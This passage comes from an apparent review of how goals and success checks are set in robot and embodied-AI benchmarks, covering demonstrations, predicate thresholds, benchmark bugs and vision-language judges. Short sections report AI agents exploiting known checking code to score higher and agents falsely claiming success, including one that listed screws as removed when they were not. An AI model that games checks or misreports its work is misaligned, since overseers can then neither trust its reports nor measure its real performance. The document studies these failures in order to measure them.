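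In the coffee example, R has six actions. Plan C takes four more to close the machine, switch it off, pick up the cup and set it on the table. Even if its coffee satisfies the goal, its weighted score is 6/10, or 0.6. Plan A, which performs R's six actions in a different order, keeps its full score. Path weighting is much milder than copying the end state because it uses only the number of actions in the demonstration, but that number depends on when the demonstrator considered the job finished.

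Whether a demonstration's length is a fair standard also depends on what information the demonstrator had. ALFRED's demonstrations come from a planning program that is given the location of every object, so they contain no searching. When five people attempted 100 of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, they completed 91.0%, and the length weighting reduced this to 85.8%. Their successes kept about 94% of their credit on average, so the penalty for looking around was small. In familiar rooms, the weighting halved the best trained model's score, from 4.0% to 2.0%. Some of that penalty was fair, since one of the models' faults was heating the same egg in the microwave several times. Shridhar and colleagues publish both versions of each score, so a reader can ignore the weighting where the reference length seems a poor standard.

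The BEHAVIOR Challenge bases its time limits on the demonstrators' pace. According to Larchenko and colleagues, the limit was twice the mean duration of a task's human demonstrations in 2025 and 1.5 times the mean in 2026. *Robo Harness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lists the 2025 limits for ten of the tasks, including 4,299 simulation steps for turning on a radio. At 30 steps a second, that is about 143 seconds, so the demonstrators' mean was about 72 seconds. The 2026 Challenge kept the task and its demonstrations, so the new limit should be about 107 seconds. A robot that needs two minutes would have finished in time in 2025 but not in 2026, although the goal is the same.

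Within the time limit, a robot's pace doesn't affect its Q-score, so most robots that move a little slower than a person lose no points. Recordings of the same task vary in length by only about 20%, which suggests that even slow demonstrators would usually have finished in time. Larchenko and colleagues' score on the 50 tasks used in both years rose from 0.260 to 0.371 under the tighter limit, so the limit can't have been their main obstacle.

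A time limit based on how long a user would be willing to wait would be independent of the demonstrators. But the tasks differ so much in length (the 2025 limit for picking up toys was about 21 minutes) that it is convenient to set each limit as a multiple of the demonstrators' time. This requires the agent to resemble the demonstrators in a small way, which seems acceptable as long as the multiple is generous.

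### Rules taken from the videos

An agent can't reach even a perfect goal if the simulator doesn't allow the actions it needs. Ego2World takes its rules from cooking videos, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that new combinations of actions fail if they fall outside those rules, even when they are physically plausible.

Their rule for slicing a cucumber, for example, requires a whole cucumber and a knife in the hand. Unless another rule covers half a cucumber, an agent that cuts it in two first can't slice the halves. If no cook in the videos used a cafetière, the simulator would have no rule for making coffee in one. An agent could then meet the goal "some cup contains coffee" only by making capsule coffee, even though the goal doesn't mention capsules.

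Replaying the reference procedure earns a perfect score for action overlap, task completion and end state, even though the simulator rejects many of its individual actions. The scorer compares the reference with itself, so the perfect score isn't evidence that the rules are adequate.

Hand-written rules can have the same effect. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the original BEHAVIOR benchmark to 1,000 activities, some of which involve processes too complex to simulate. For these, annotators and researchers wrote rules that turn one set of objects into another. One rule removes rust from garden tools with emery paper or a whetstone, but a person might use wire wool. Another makes gazpacho by combining the ingredients in a saucepan. A robot that used a blender instead, as many cooks would, might get no gazpacho unless another rule allowed it.

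This seems the most serious way a procedure can return, because rewriting the goal doesn't fix it. Someone has to think of the missing method and add a rule for it. A developer could at least list the actions the simulator rejects and have a person separate the impossible ones from those that only lack a rule.

### Repairing the copied goal

The copied coffee goal is easier to fix. Its writer can ask, for each of the five facts, whether the person who wanted coffee would mind if that fact were false.

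1. **Drop incidental facts.** Most people wouldn't mind if the machine were closed, off or empty afterwards, or if the cup had left the spout. That leaves "cup 1 contains coffee".
2. **Replace named objects.** Cup 1 was just the cup that the demonstrator picked up, so the goal becomes "some cup contains coffee".
3. **Add what people do require.** A robot that pushes a cup under the stream halfway through brewing would meet this goal, but half a cup isn't what the person wanted. Ego2World records whether an amount is full, partial or empty, so the author can require a full cup.

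With illustrative predicate names, the result is:

(exists (?c - cup) (and (contains ?c coffee) (full ?c)))

The author can then test each version of the goal on attempts that should pass and attempts that should fail. Here the copied goal requires all five facts.

| Attempt | Copied goal | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Plan A (valid reordering) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
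| Plan C (other capsule, tidied up) | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Full cup from a cafetière, in cup 2 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Plan B (no cup) | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Cup added halfway through | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The copied goal is too strict and too lax at once. It rejects two good attempts and accepts the half-full cup, because its five facts say nothing about amounts. (WSR does compare amounts, so it would have caught this.)

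Good near misses are harder to invent than good reorderings. One mechanical method is to delete a single action from R, which gives six faulty procedures. In the simulated kitchen, none of them puts coffee in a cup, so all six already fail after step 2. An author who tested only with these would have stopped there and missed the half-full cup.

Some people would also want the machine switched off. If the author adds this condition, Plan C still passes, but R and Plan A fail because they leave the machine on. If the person who asked for coffee does want it off, then the demonstrator forgot to switch it off, and R should fail even though it is the goal's own demonstration. The recording doesn't show whether that person cares about the machine, so the author has to ask them.

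Replacing a named object with "some" can also go wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a glass that has to be filled with orange juice when there are two bottles. If the simulator treats each bottle's juice as a separate object, the goal "there exists some orange juice that fills the glass" fails when a robot uses half of each bottle, because neither bottle's juice fills the glass alone. They solve this by treating all the orange juice in a scene as one object, so an author can no longer ask for some of the juice to be cold and some warm.

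### Goals from people who never saw a recording

Li and colleagues' annotators wrote their goals without having seen a demonstration, so they couldn't copy one. The original BEHAVIOR's freelancers had worked the same way. To decide which objects each activity should involve, other workers collected five articles about it from the how-to website WikiHow. Software extracted the noun phrases, and people then removed everything that wasn't a physical object.

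The annotators could also choose how general to make a goal. For putting away groceries, they could ask for any five pieces of fruit instead of two apples and three bananas. But a goal that requires a "container" to be filled with water becomes impossible if the simulator supplies a cloth bag, so Li and colleagues let annotators apply a property to a category only if everything in the category has that property.

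On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers gave these definitions an average of 4.97 for the relevance of the goals to the activity and 4.98 for reasonableness. But a reasonable definition can still leave something out or exclude a good result, and none of the four questions reviewers answered was about either problem. BEHAVIOR-1K also has only one definition of each activity, so it can't be used to measure how much people disagree.

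The procedure can also return through the annotator's list. A how-to article describes a particular way of doing something, and its nouns include the tools for that method. If every article on cleaning a rusty iron mentions emery paper, the list will include emery paper and may not include any alternative. The goal can still be neutral, since "the iron has no rust on it" doesn't mention a tool, but the robot's kitchen will be stocked for the method in the articles.

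Annotators influence a goal much less than copying an end state does, and their influence comes from several writers instead of one demonstrator. Goals written by annotators are probably the best starting point for common chores. They work less well for a request like "make my coffee the way I showed you", because the annotator doesn't know what that way is.

### Goals from language models

Language models can also write goals without a recording, and *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) compares this with giving the model a demonstration. The comparison used six simulated tasks, such as changing an engine's oil and fetching ingredients for cooking, with ten trials of each. A model had to describe the task in PDDL, and a planning program then looked for a plan.

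NL2Plan, an existing system that works from text, produced a description with a workable plan in 47% of trials, but the plan fitted the demonstrated task in only 7% of trials. PDDL-ART, which used the same language model (OpenAI's o3) but also had a demonstration, achieved 92% and 80% respectively.

The first pair of figures is the fairer comparison, because a description that allows no plan is useless whatever the person wanted. More than half of NL2Plan's descriptions allowed no plan. The other pair measures how well each plan fits a demonstration that only PDDL-ART had seen. PDDL-ART could also correct its description after a simulated robot had tried the plan, so not all of its lead comes from the demonstration. Current models would probably do better from text alone than o3, which is now an old model.

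Cheng and colleagues tested a language model that described the kitchen directly from the narration, and their audit put its rate of unsupported content at 48%. Some of that content was cleaning up that the cook hadn't done. This is clearly a mistake in a record of what happened in the video, but in a goal, "the machine is closed afterwards" might be a good guess at what people want, even though no one in the video closed it. A model that reports demonstrations poorly could still be useful for suggesting conditions that the demonstrator neglected, provided that a person checks them.

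### Inferring a goal from one demonstration

PDDL-ART constructs its descriptions in four stages:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, receives one successful demonstration, a list of objects and the names of the available actions. It also gets a short written description of the task that includes what counts as success. From these, it writes the start, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action.
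2. Software checks the syntax, and a planner looks for a plan. If there is no plan, or if the goal is already true at the start, the model revises its description.
3. The model compares the start state with the first image of the demonstration, and the plan with the written description.
4. A simulated robot carries out the plan. For each action, software uses dynamic time warping to find the most similar part of the demonstration. The model checks whether the action's preconditions and effects hold in both, and revises the description if they don't.

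Checking whether a goal is already true matters when the start and end look alike. To change the oil, the robot unscrews the oil cap, pours in the oil and screws the cap back on. A goal of "the cap is fastened" would be true before the robot moved. Kamale and Berenson suggest the model may need to invent a predicate such as *IsOpenedOnce*, which becomes true when the cap comes off and stays true.

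*IsOpenedOnce* avoids the empty plan, but it also puts part of the procedure into the goal. The engine's owner wants fresh oil in it and doesn't separately care whether the cap was opened. If the state records whether there is fresh oil, and the robot can pour only with the cap off, then "fresh oil in the engine and cap fastened" is enough. *IsOpenedOnce* would be a good goal only if opening and closing the cap were the whole task, as it is in another of their tests.

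With the newer model GPT-5.5, 55% of trials produced a plan that fitted the demonstration before any correction, 77% after the checks that don't involve the robot, and 93.3% after all the checks. For the oil change, the number of trials that did so rose from zero out of ten to three and then nine. The best alternative, in which GPT-5.5 looked at the images, reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly, reached 78.3%.

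These results show that PDDL-ART usually recovers the demonstrated task, but not that its goals would accept other good ways of doing it. The final check compares the robot's run with the demonstration, so it may even push the description towards the demonstrated method. Kamale and Berenson also note that each description contains only the predicates and actions inferred from its demonstration. Like the agent without a cafetière rule, a robot would have no action for using a tool the demonstrator hadn't touched.

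The written success criterion also gives the model part of the goal. If someone has already written "the old filter is off and the new one is installed", the model mostly has to translate the goal rather than infer it. That is still useful, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could work out what someone wants from the recording alone.

### Separating requirements from choices

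In *KnowDemo*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to separate the goal explicitly from the demonstrated procedure. They want to generate varied training data for robots from a single video of a person, so they need to know what the robot may do differently. A vision-language model divides the content of the video into conditions that must hold, contacts and movements the person happened to use, and acceptable variations.

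In one video, a person puts a banana in a drawer and closes the drawer by its handle. The required result is a closed drawer with the banana inside. The person's use of the handle is only a reference, so the system also generates runs in which the robot pushes the front of the drawer. In another task, the robot puts an orange and a banana on a plate in either order.

The model requires one step to come before another only if the earlier step produces a state that the later one needs. The person's actual order stays in the record as a reference. This is a better default than requiring the demonstrated order, because the person's habits don't become requirements unless someone can identify what depends on them.

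In the coffee task, inserting the capsule requires an open machine and a capsule in the hand, so the rule puts opening and taking first. Switching on requires a loaded machine, so it comes after inserting. If the model infers that the cup is needed only for the final step, when the coffee appears, the rule allows ten orders instead of eight, and in two of them the agent switches the machine on before the cup is in place. This would be harmless in Ego2World, where the coffee appears only while the agent waits, but a real machine would start pouring into the drip tray. The accuracy of the inferred order therefore depends on how accurately the model identifies what each step needs.

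The rule can also miss cases where the order of two steps matters to people for reasons other than making the second step possible. Someone can slice bread without washing their hands first, so the rule could miss that order. A model with some common sense might add "clean hands" as a condition for handling food, but that knowledge wouldn't come from watching the person slice.

Most of the separation between the goal and the demonstrated procedure has to come from background knowledge. A video of a hand closing a drawer by its handle doesn't show that pushing the front would be just as good. Gao and colleagues therefore label what the model observed separately from what it deduced. If the model can't resolve something essential after looking again, the system stops instead of guessing.

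Their evidence that the method produces more variety is thin so far. It found two ways to do the drawer task and two to do the fruit task, while a version that kept the person's contacts and order found one for each. Both versions found only one way to close a microwave. Another test compared ways of choosing how the robot should grip a cup. When the model chose the type of grip based on the whole task, all 50 candidate grips for putting the cup in a drawer led to a complete plan, compared with 29 of 50 when it chose without regard to the task. For taking a cup from under an open drawer, the numbers were 45 and 23. There, the person had gripped the cup palm down, while the robot approached from the side to avoid the drawer above.

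This is good evidence that robots benefit from treating a person's grip as optional, but it doesn't show that the inferred conditions are what the person wanted. Gao and colleagues say their checks can't establish this. If the model misreads a video, it could exclude a good alternative or allow a bad one, and every generated run would then pass a check against the wrong conditions. Gao and colleagues suggest that several demonstrations could improve the inference.

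### What a second demonstration adds

One recording of the coffee task puts 15 pairs of actions in order, and any of those orderings might be required. If a second successful recording reverses an ordering, that ordering isn't required. If the second person works in Plan A's order, their recording reverses exactly the four orderings that don't matter, so two recordings are enough to recover the whole partial order.

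Inferring that the order of steps is free takes far fewer recordings than a scorer needs when it uses the recordings as references. Even when someone sets out ten cups, two recordings are enough if the second reverses the order of the first, because every pair of cups then appears in both orders.

The choice of recordings matters more than the number. If the second person had followed R except for taking the capsule before opening the machine, the recording would have removed one ordering instead of four. The method also assumes that every requirement has the form "this before that", so it can't represent a rule such as "rinse the cup first, unless it has just come out of the dishwasher".

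Variation in other details helps in similar ways. If people use different cups, the goal probably shouldn't specify a particular one. If one person closes the machine afterwards and another leaves it open, and both count as successes, the goal probably shouldn't specify whether the machine ends up open or closed. If the machine is already open when a recording starts and the person inserts the capsule straight away, we learn that the machine has to be open, but that opening it isn't a required step.

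What people never vary remains ambiguous. Suppose that *n* independent recordings all have the same ordering. Let *p* be the probability we gave to its being required before seeing any of them, and let *q* be the chance that a person would use that order even if it were free. If successful recordings always respect a required order, then:

probability that the order is required = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *q*ⁿ)

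If people would otherwise choose either order equally often (*q* = 0.5), five recordings of the same order raise the probability from *p* = 0.5 to 97% that the task requires that order. If nine in ten people would use that order anyway (*q* = 0.9), the probability rises only to 63%. If everyone learned the same routine (*q* = 1), it stays at 50% however many recordings there are. Usually nobody knows *q*, so a large number of recordings is weaker evidence than it seems.

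In all 199 BEHAVIOR training demonstrations of cooking bacon, the tray of bacon started at about the same height in the fridge. Anyone who inferred requirements from what never varied would have concluded that this height mattered. In seven of the ten public test versions in 2026, the tray was on a lower shelf, about 41 cm further down. Larchenko and colleagues' score on the task fell to 0, from 0.757 the year before. The other three versions also scored 0, so the lower shelf can't fully explain the drop.

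Rare methods are a further problem, because someone has to decide whether they are alternatives or mistakes. Larchenko and colleagues faced this decision with closed grippers. A fully closed gripper may be pressing a button, or it may have missed the object it was meant to grasp. They allowed it to stay closed at a given stage of a task only if more than 15% of the demonstrations closed it there for at least half a second. Otherwise, the software treated the closed gripper as a missed grasp and opened it. This rule is sensible for controlling a robot, which can try again, but if used for scoring it would fail a valid method that appeared in only 10% of the demonstrations.

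An author can test whether some of the remaining conditions are necessary. After R and Plan A, 11 orderings of the coffee task are left, but five of them imply the other six. The author can have a robot try to reverse each of the five and see whether it still makes coffee. A simulator would show at once that inserting the capsule before opening the machine doesn't work.

But an experiment shows only what is needed to reach the chosen result, and it is useful only if that result is the right one. In Ego2World, switching the machine on just before placing the cup still produces a full cup, so the test would count either order as acceptable. On a real machine, the author would notice some coffee in the drip tray and would have to ask the person who wanted the coffee whether that matters.

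## Can goal predicates be checked reliably?

A coffee goal that requires a full cup is useful only if the scorer can detect when a cup is full. A physics simulator tracks positions, temperatures and particles of liquid, but it has no built-in value for "full", so someone has to write a function that converts the measurements into true or false. Srivastava and colleagues describe how the BEHAVIOR software repeats this conversion throughout an attempt and compares the result with the goal.

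### From measurements to symbols

Li and colleagues list the checking functions in BEHAVIOR-1K. Six of them work as follows:

| Predicate | True if |
|---|---|
| open | a relevant joint, such as a door hinge, is more than 5% of the way along its range |
| heated | the object's temperature is above 75°C |
| cooked | the highest temperature the food has reached is at least its cooking threshold but below its burning threshold |
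| on top of | the two objects touch, and the second is directly below the first and not also above it |
| inside | two perpendicular lines through the object's centre of mass each hit the container in both directions |
| filled | the liquid takes up more than half of the container's volume |

*iGibson 2.0 (2021)* describes the simulator behind the original BEHAVIOR, which stores the highest temperature each object has reached and uses it to check "cooked", so a fish stays cooked after it cools. "Heated" depends on the current temperature, so it becomes false when coffee goes cold.

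The rule for "filled" shows how a threshold can fail in both directions. For the coffee task it is:

*filled(cup, coffee)* is true if (volume of coffee in the cup) / (volume the cup can hold) > 0.5

Suppose the cup holds 200 ml and the machine pours 180 ml. If the robot pushes the cup under the stream late, the cup catches only 110 ml and the other 70 ml goes into the drip tray. The ratio of coffee to cup capacity is 0.55, so the attempt passes, which is a false success. If someone wants an espresso and the robot correctly brews 40 ml into the same cup, the ratio is 0.2 and the attempt fails, which is a false failure. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reject the late attempt, but it would also reject a coffee with room left for milk.

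The "inside" predicate has no numerical threshold, but it can also give wrong results. If a long spoon stands in a mug, its centre of mass may be above the rim. No line through that point can hit the mug in both directions, so the spoon doesn't count as inside. If the spoon hangs through the mug's handle instead, a vertical line through its centre of mass can hit the handle above and below, and a horizontal line can hit the mug on one side and the handle on the other, so the spoon counts as inside.

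Goals about position usually need a tolerance. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let a user choose which *k* variables matter and count an attempt as successful if the average squared difference from the target is small enough:

(1/*k*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)² ≤ ε

Here *s*ᵢ is the current value of a chosen variable, *g*ᵢ is its target and ε is the tolerance. Suppose ε is 6 cm² and a cup is 4 cm too far left but otherwise in the right place. If the user chooses the two horizontal coordinates, the average squared error is 16/2 = 8 cm², and the attempt fails. If the user adds the height, which was already right, the average drops to 16/3 ≈ 5.3 cm², and the attempt passes with the cup in the same place.

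Often no tolerance is obviously correct. *AssemState (2026)*, a study of furniture assembly, counts a part as stable if it drifts, drops and rotates less than set limits after release. When the researchers loosened or tightened all three limits together, the share of stable parts changed gradually. They therefore treat the test as a rough check of support, not as proof that the parts have been joined properly.

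### Faults in published benchmarks

The best evidence of how often such checks go wrong in practice comes from *Faster and Better?*, an audit by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They compared a robot policy with faster versions that approximate its calculations. Approximation shouldn't add skill, so they investigated tasks on which a faster version scored higher than the original. They then looked for similar faults elsewhere in seven benchmarks, including LIBERO and RoboCasa, and found 22 bugs and four design limitations.

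In one task, the instruction was to put a shoe on a mat. The instruction didn't mention direction, but the checker required the toe to point the same way as in the training demonstrations, so it rejected shoes that were on the mat but faced the other way. After the researchers removed this requirement, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, and one faster version's rose from 68% to 69%.

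Another task is to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. A faster version knocked the bottle off the table, and it rolled into the region the checker accepted. When the researchers also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the faster version's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%. Someone who only wants the bottle in the bin might not care how it got there, so whether this is a false success depends partly on whether the instruction to pick it up matters.

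The largest correction was in LIBERO-PRO, which alters LIBERO's tasks. In one altered task, the policy received the old instruction to turn on the stove, while the checker required the stove to be off. On one group of altered tasks, fixing the benchmark raised the original policy's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2%. Chen and colleagues emphasize that this moved the policy from last to first among the four versions, but the change in absolute score is much more important, because the versions were within one percentage point of each other both before and after the fix.

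A threshold can also determine which policy looks better. In a scanning task with a 25 mm tolerance, the original policy succeeded 31% of the time and a faster one 36%. With a 50 mm tolerance, the original succeeded 58% of the time and the faster one 50%. Publishing results for several tolerances would show whether a ranking depends on the tolerance chosen.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of all success checks are wrong, because the researchers deliberately started with suspicious results. BEHAVIOR also wasn't among the seven benchmarks. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that benchmarks report success rates far more often than the error rates of their checks. It does give figures from tests of OpenRUA, a system that lets a coding agent control a robot. The developers traced 79 of 413 failed attempts to a success criterion that the instruction didn't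 mention and 19 to a predicate that contradicted the instruction, together nearly a quarter of the failures.

An agent that can read the checking code can learn where that code departs from the instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes an experiment on the RoboDojo benchmark in which researchers built two skill libraries for the same agent. The first came from practice with access to the checking code and detailed scores, and the second from practice with only pass-or-fail results. On 16 tasks whose criteria disagreed with their instructions, the agent succeeded in 51.6% of attempts with the first library and 27.8% with the second. When the researchers rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and rescored the same attempts, the success rates were 45.0% and 47.2%, so the first library's advantage came from knowledge of the original checking code.

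Language models now write many success checks. In *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested programs from four systems, including their own, EmbodiedStudio, on 20 tabletop tasks. They used two successful and four unsuccessful sequences per task.

| System | Requirements attempted | Requirements expressed correctly | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
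|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 72.0% | 38.0% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| RoboGen | 93.7% | 62.7% | 0% | 100% |
| RoboLab | 94.3% | 56.9% | 6.3% | 47.5% |
| EmbodiedStudio | 96.3% | 92.4% | 0% | 35.0% |

RoboGen's programs never accepted a failure because they rejected everything. EmbodiedStudio's programs were the most accurate overall, but they would still report a policy's true success rate of 80% as about 52%. These rates are rough because the sample is small, but they show that a program can refer to nearly every requirement and still be a poor check.

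### When to check

As noted earlier, a robot that fills a cup and then knocks it over passes if the scorer counts a goal once it is reached, but fails if the goal has to hold at the end. Suppose this happens within a limit of 60 seconds:

| Time | What happens | Is there a full cup of coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39 s | the robot prepares the machine and brews | no |
| 40–54 s | the full cup stands under the spout | yes |
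| 55 s | the robot's arm knocks the cup over | no |
| 60 s | time runs out | no |

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories (2026)* checks at the end for its LIBERO results and explicitly excludes goals that a robot reached only briefly.

For the same set of attempts, counting a goal as met if it is reached at any point gives a success rate at least as high as checking only at the end. The two methods give the same rate if the simulator stops each attempt as soon as the goal becomes true. The coffee attempt would then end at 40 seconds, before the robot could spill anything. Two benchmarks can therefore both be described as checking the end state and still score the same robot differently, because only one of them stops attempts early.

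When the simulator stops the agent at the first success, the agent also doesn't have to recognize that it has finished. A home robot has no simulator to stop it, so it has to decide for itself when the task is done.

### Finishing a task and knowing it

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a benchmark called VIGIL to measure this separately. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, with tasks such as finding an object, switching something on or reporting whether a door is open. The agent sees only first-person images and gets no confirmation that its actions worked. It has to end each episode with a report, such as "success" or "closed", which the software compares with the true state. There are two scores:

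- *W* is 1 if the task's condition is true in the final state, and 0 otherwise.
- *B* is 1 if *W* is 1 and the agent also ended with a correct report, and 0 otherwise.

They tested 20 models. The table gives the average scores for five of them, as percentages.

| Model | *W* | *B* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
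| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 30.7 | 26.4 | 4.3 |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks, but their overall success differed by 19.7 points. InternVL often reached the goal and then carried on until it ran out of steps. Qwen completed fewer tasks with reasoning turned on, but had a higher overall score because it reported its results much more reliably.

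The researchers also gave agents more feedback on whether their actions had worked. This generally raised *W* but improved the reports only of models whose reports already tracked the state of the world. Better control alone therefore didn't help the others recognize when to stop. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date.

The difference between *W* and *B* doesn't reveal false claims of success, which are a serious mistake. If an agent says it has switched off the stove when it hasn't, both scores are 0, so the difference is 0 too. VIGIL therefore records false reports separately. They also happen with real machines. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that controlled equipment for taking apart electric-car batteries. In one test condition, 11 of its 13 failures were false claims of success, in which it listed screws as removed when they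 were still in place.

Whether the robot's report should affect the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone who asked for the lamp to be on has what they wanted even if the robot keeps wandering around. But they can't rely on that robot to start the next chore or to tell them when something has gone wrong. It seems best to publish both scores, as VIGIL does.

### A goal met by an impossible plan

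Some benchmarks test written plans in a symbolic simulator, without any physics. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, built one that checks each action's preconditions. When a precondition isn't met, the software records an error but continues with the rest of the plan, so that developers can see everything that went wrong. It then gives two verdicts:

- **Engine-Pass:** every goal condition is true at the end, whether or not there were errors.
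- **Strict-Pass:** every goal condition is true at the end and there were no errors.

In one example, a robot has to put a candle in a gift basket, which starts closed. A plan that skips opening the basket may still satisfy part of the goal in the simulator, although this would be physically impossible. Similarly, a plan for making coffee might insert the capsule without opening the machine. If the simulator still recorded the capsule as inserted, the later steps would work and the goal would be satisfied. A satisfied goal proves that a plan is executable only if the simulator prevents impossible steps from having any effect, as Ego2World's does.

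Shi and colleagues also use these checks to train a planner. If *g* is the share of goal conditions met, the reward for the plan itself is:

reward = −0.5 + 2.5*g* − (1 if there was any error) + (0.5 if *g* = 1)

A complete plan with no errors scores 2.5, a complete plan with an impossible step scores 1.5, and an error-free plan that meets half the goal scores 0.75. The trained planner had a Strict-Pass score of 97.3% on BEHAVIOR-1K tasks.

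Strict-Pass can be too strict for an agent that learns as it goes. The Ego2World agent that tried to insert a capsule before finding one would fail Strict-Pass, even though the error did no harm and the agent then found the capsule and made coffee. Recording errors is useful, but an error should disqualify a run only if the result depended on it or if it would have caused damage.

A plan with no symbolic errors can still fail physically, and even a physics simulator can make a task too easy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found a simulated hammer that weighed 1 gram instead of about 600. When they corrected the weight, the success rates of four versions of a policy fell from 79–87% to 19–27%. Some of this drop came from testing the policies on a weight they hadn't trained with. In a similar task with a fan, retraining with the correct weight raised the original policy's success rate from 38% to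 53%.

### Real robots

In a real kitchen, software can't read the state of a cup directly, so a person, a sensor or a vision model has to determine it. People don't always agree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, pause, and then tip over the empty cup while putting it down. Two of them thought the attempt had failed, and one thought it had succeeded.

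One recommendation is to write detailed success criteria before the evaluation, such as "placed the cup back on the table without tipping it over". Someone other than the writer should apply the criteria, because a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities. Another recommendation is to alternate between policies without telling the evaluator which one is running.

Sensors work well when the goal corresponds to something easy to measure. To tell whether an arm was touching anything, Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a sensor that read about 20 without contact and over 500 with it. Their threshold of 100 was far from both, so small errors in the readings wouldn't matter. A scale under the cup could show whether it had gained 180 grams, but not whether the liquid was coffee.

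Vision-language models can judge many more kinds of goal. *FailBench (2026)* tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges did much better when success was visible from large movements than when it depended on fine contact. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that none exceeded 0.60 on contact-dependent assembly tasks. Cropping the image to the important area improved the best judge's score by 2.3 points.

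Some newer judges are more accurate in familiar settings. According to the same survey, RoboJev-27B had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a robot arm, in surroundings that also appeared in its training data. On robots and laboratories it hadn't trained on, it was no better at telling success from failure than the model it was built from. *FailBench* found that judges fine-tuned to detect failures did worse on data other than their own than general-purpose models did.

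Where studies report the direction of the errors, judges tend to accept failures. The survey gives several examples:

- The judge in a system called Thea was right about 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and every error was a false success.
- The judge in RoboTwin 2.0, which generates training data, accepted 61 of 101 failed runs.
- One agent tuned its own success detector on just 16 attempts. The detector then declared success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases.

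The wording of an instruction can also change the verdict. When researchers paraphrased the instructions for 613 real-robot recordings, GPT-5.1 rated the same recording a success under one wording and a failure under another in 15.3% of cases.

We can estimate how such errors distort a comparison. If *p* is the true success rate, *m* the share of successes that the judge rejects and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, then:

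measured success rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose *m* and *f* are both 23%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time then appears to succeed 34% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 66% of the time. The ranking is still right, but the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 32.

If people label a sample of the attempts, a researcher can estimate the error rates *m* and *f* and use them to estimate *p*. But this works only if the error rates are the same for every policy. In one simulated study that the survey describes, some failed attempts left an object hovering at a tray. After the researchers improved the controller, these failures became much rarer, but the remaining ones were harder to see, and the share that the judge accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

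### Noisy checks and exact resemblance scores

Scores for resemblance to a demonstration have none of these problems once the actions are in a list. Anyone who computes the length of the longest common subsequence of two lists will get the same number, and the calculation needs no threshold or camera. Action error is just as repeatable because it is calculated directly from recorded movements. But if a robot's actions have to be labelled from video first, someone still has to decide whether it grasped the cup.

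A repeatable score can still be wrong. Longest common subsequence always ranks Plan B, which makes no coffee, above Plan A, which does. A judge that makes independent errors 23% of the time would pass A and fail B in 59% of comparisons, do the opposite in 5%, and give both the same verdict in the rest. More attempts would make the judge's average more reliable, but they would not correct the ranking by longest common subsequence.

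In Cowling's robot-arm experiment, the policy with the lowest action error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, while π0.5 had a higher error and succeeded in 73%. A judge with the same 23% error rates would put their success rates at about 24% and 62%, so it would still rank them correctly.

The advantage is smaller when success depends on fine contact. With a balanced accuracy of 0.60 and equal error rates, the 70-point gap between those two policies would shrink to 14 points, and comparing similar policies would take a very large number of attempts. Action error might then be the better guide for choosing between versions of one policy, as in Yang and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where it closely tracked success. Even there, someone first had to check many attempts for success to learn that action error could be trusted.
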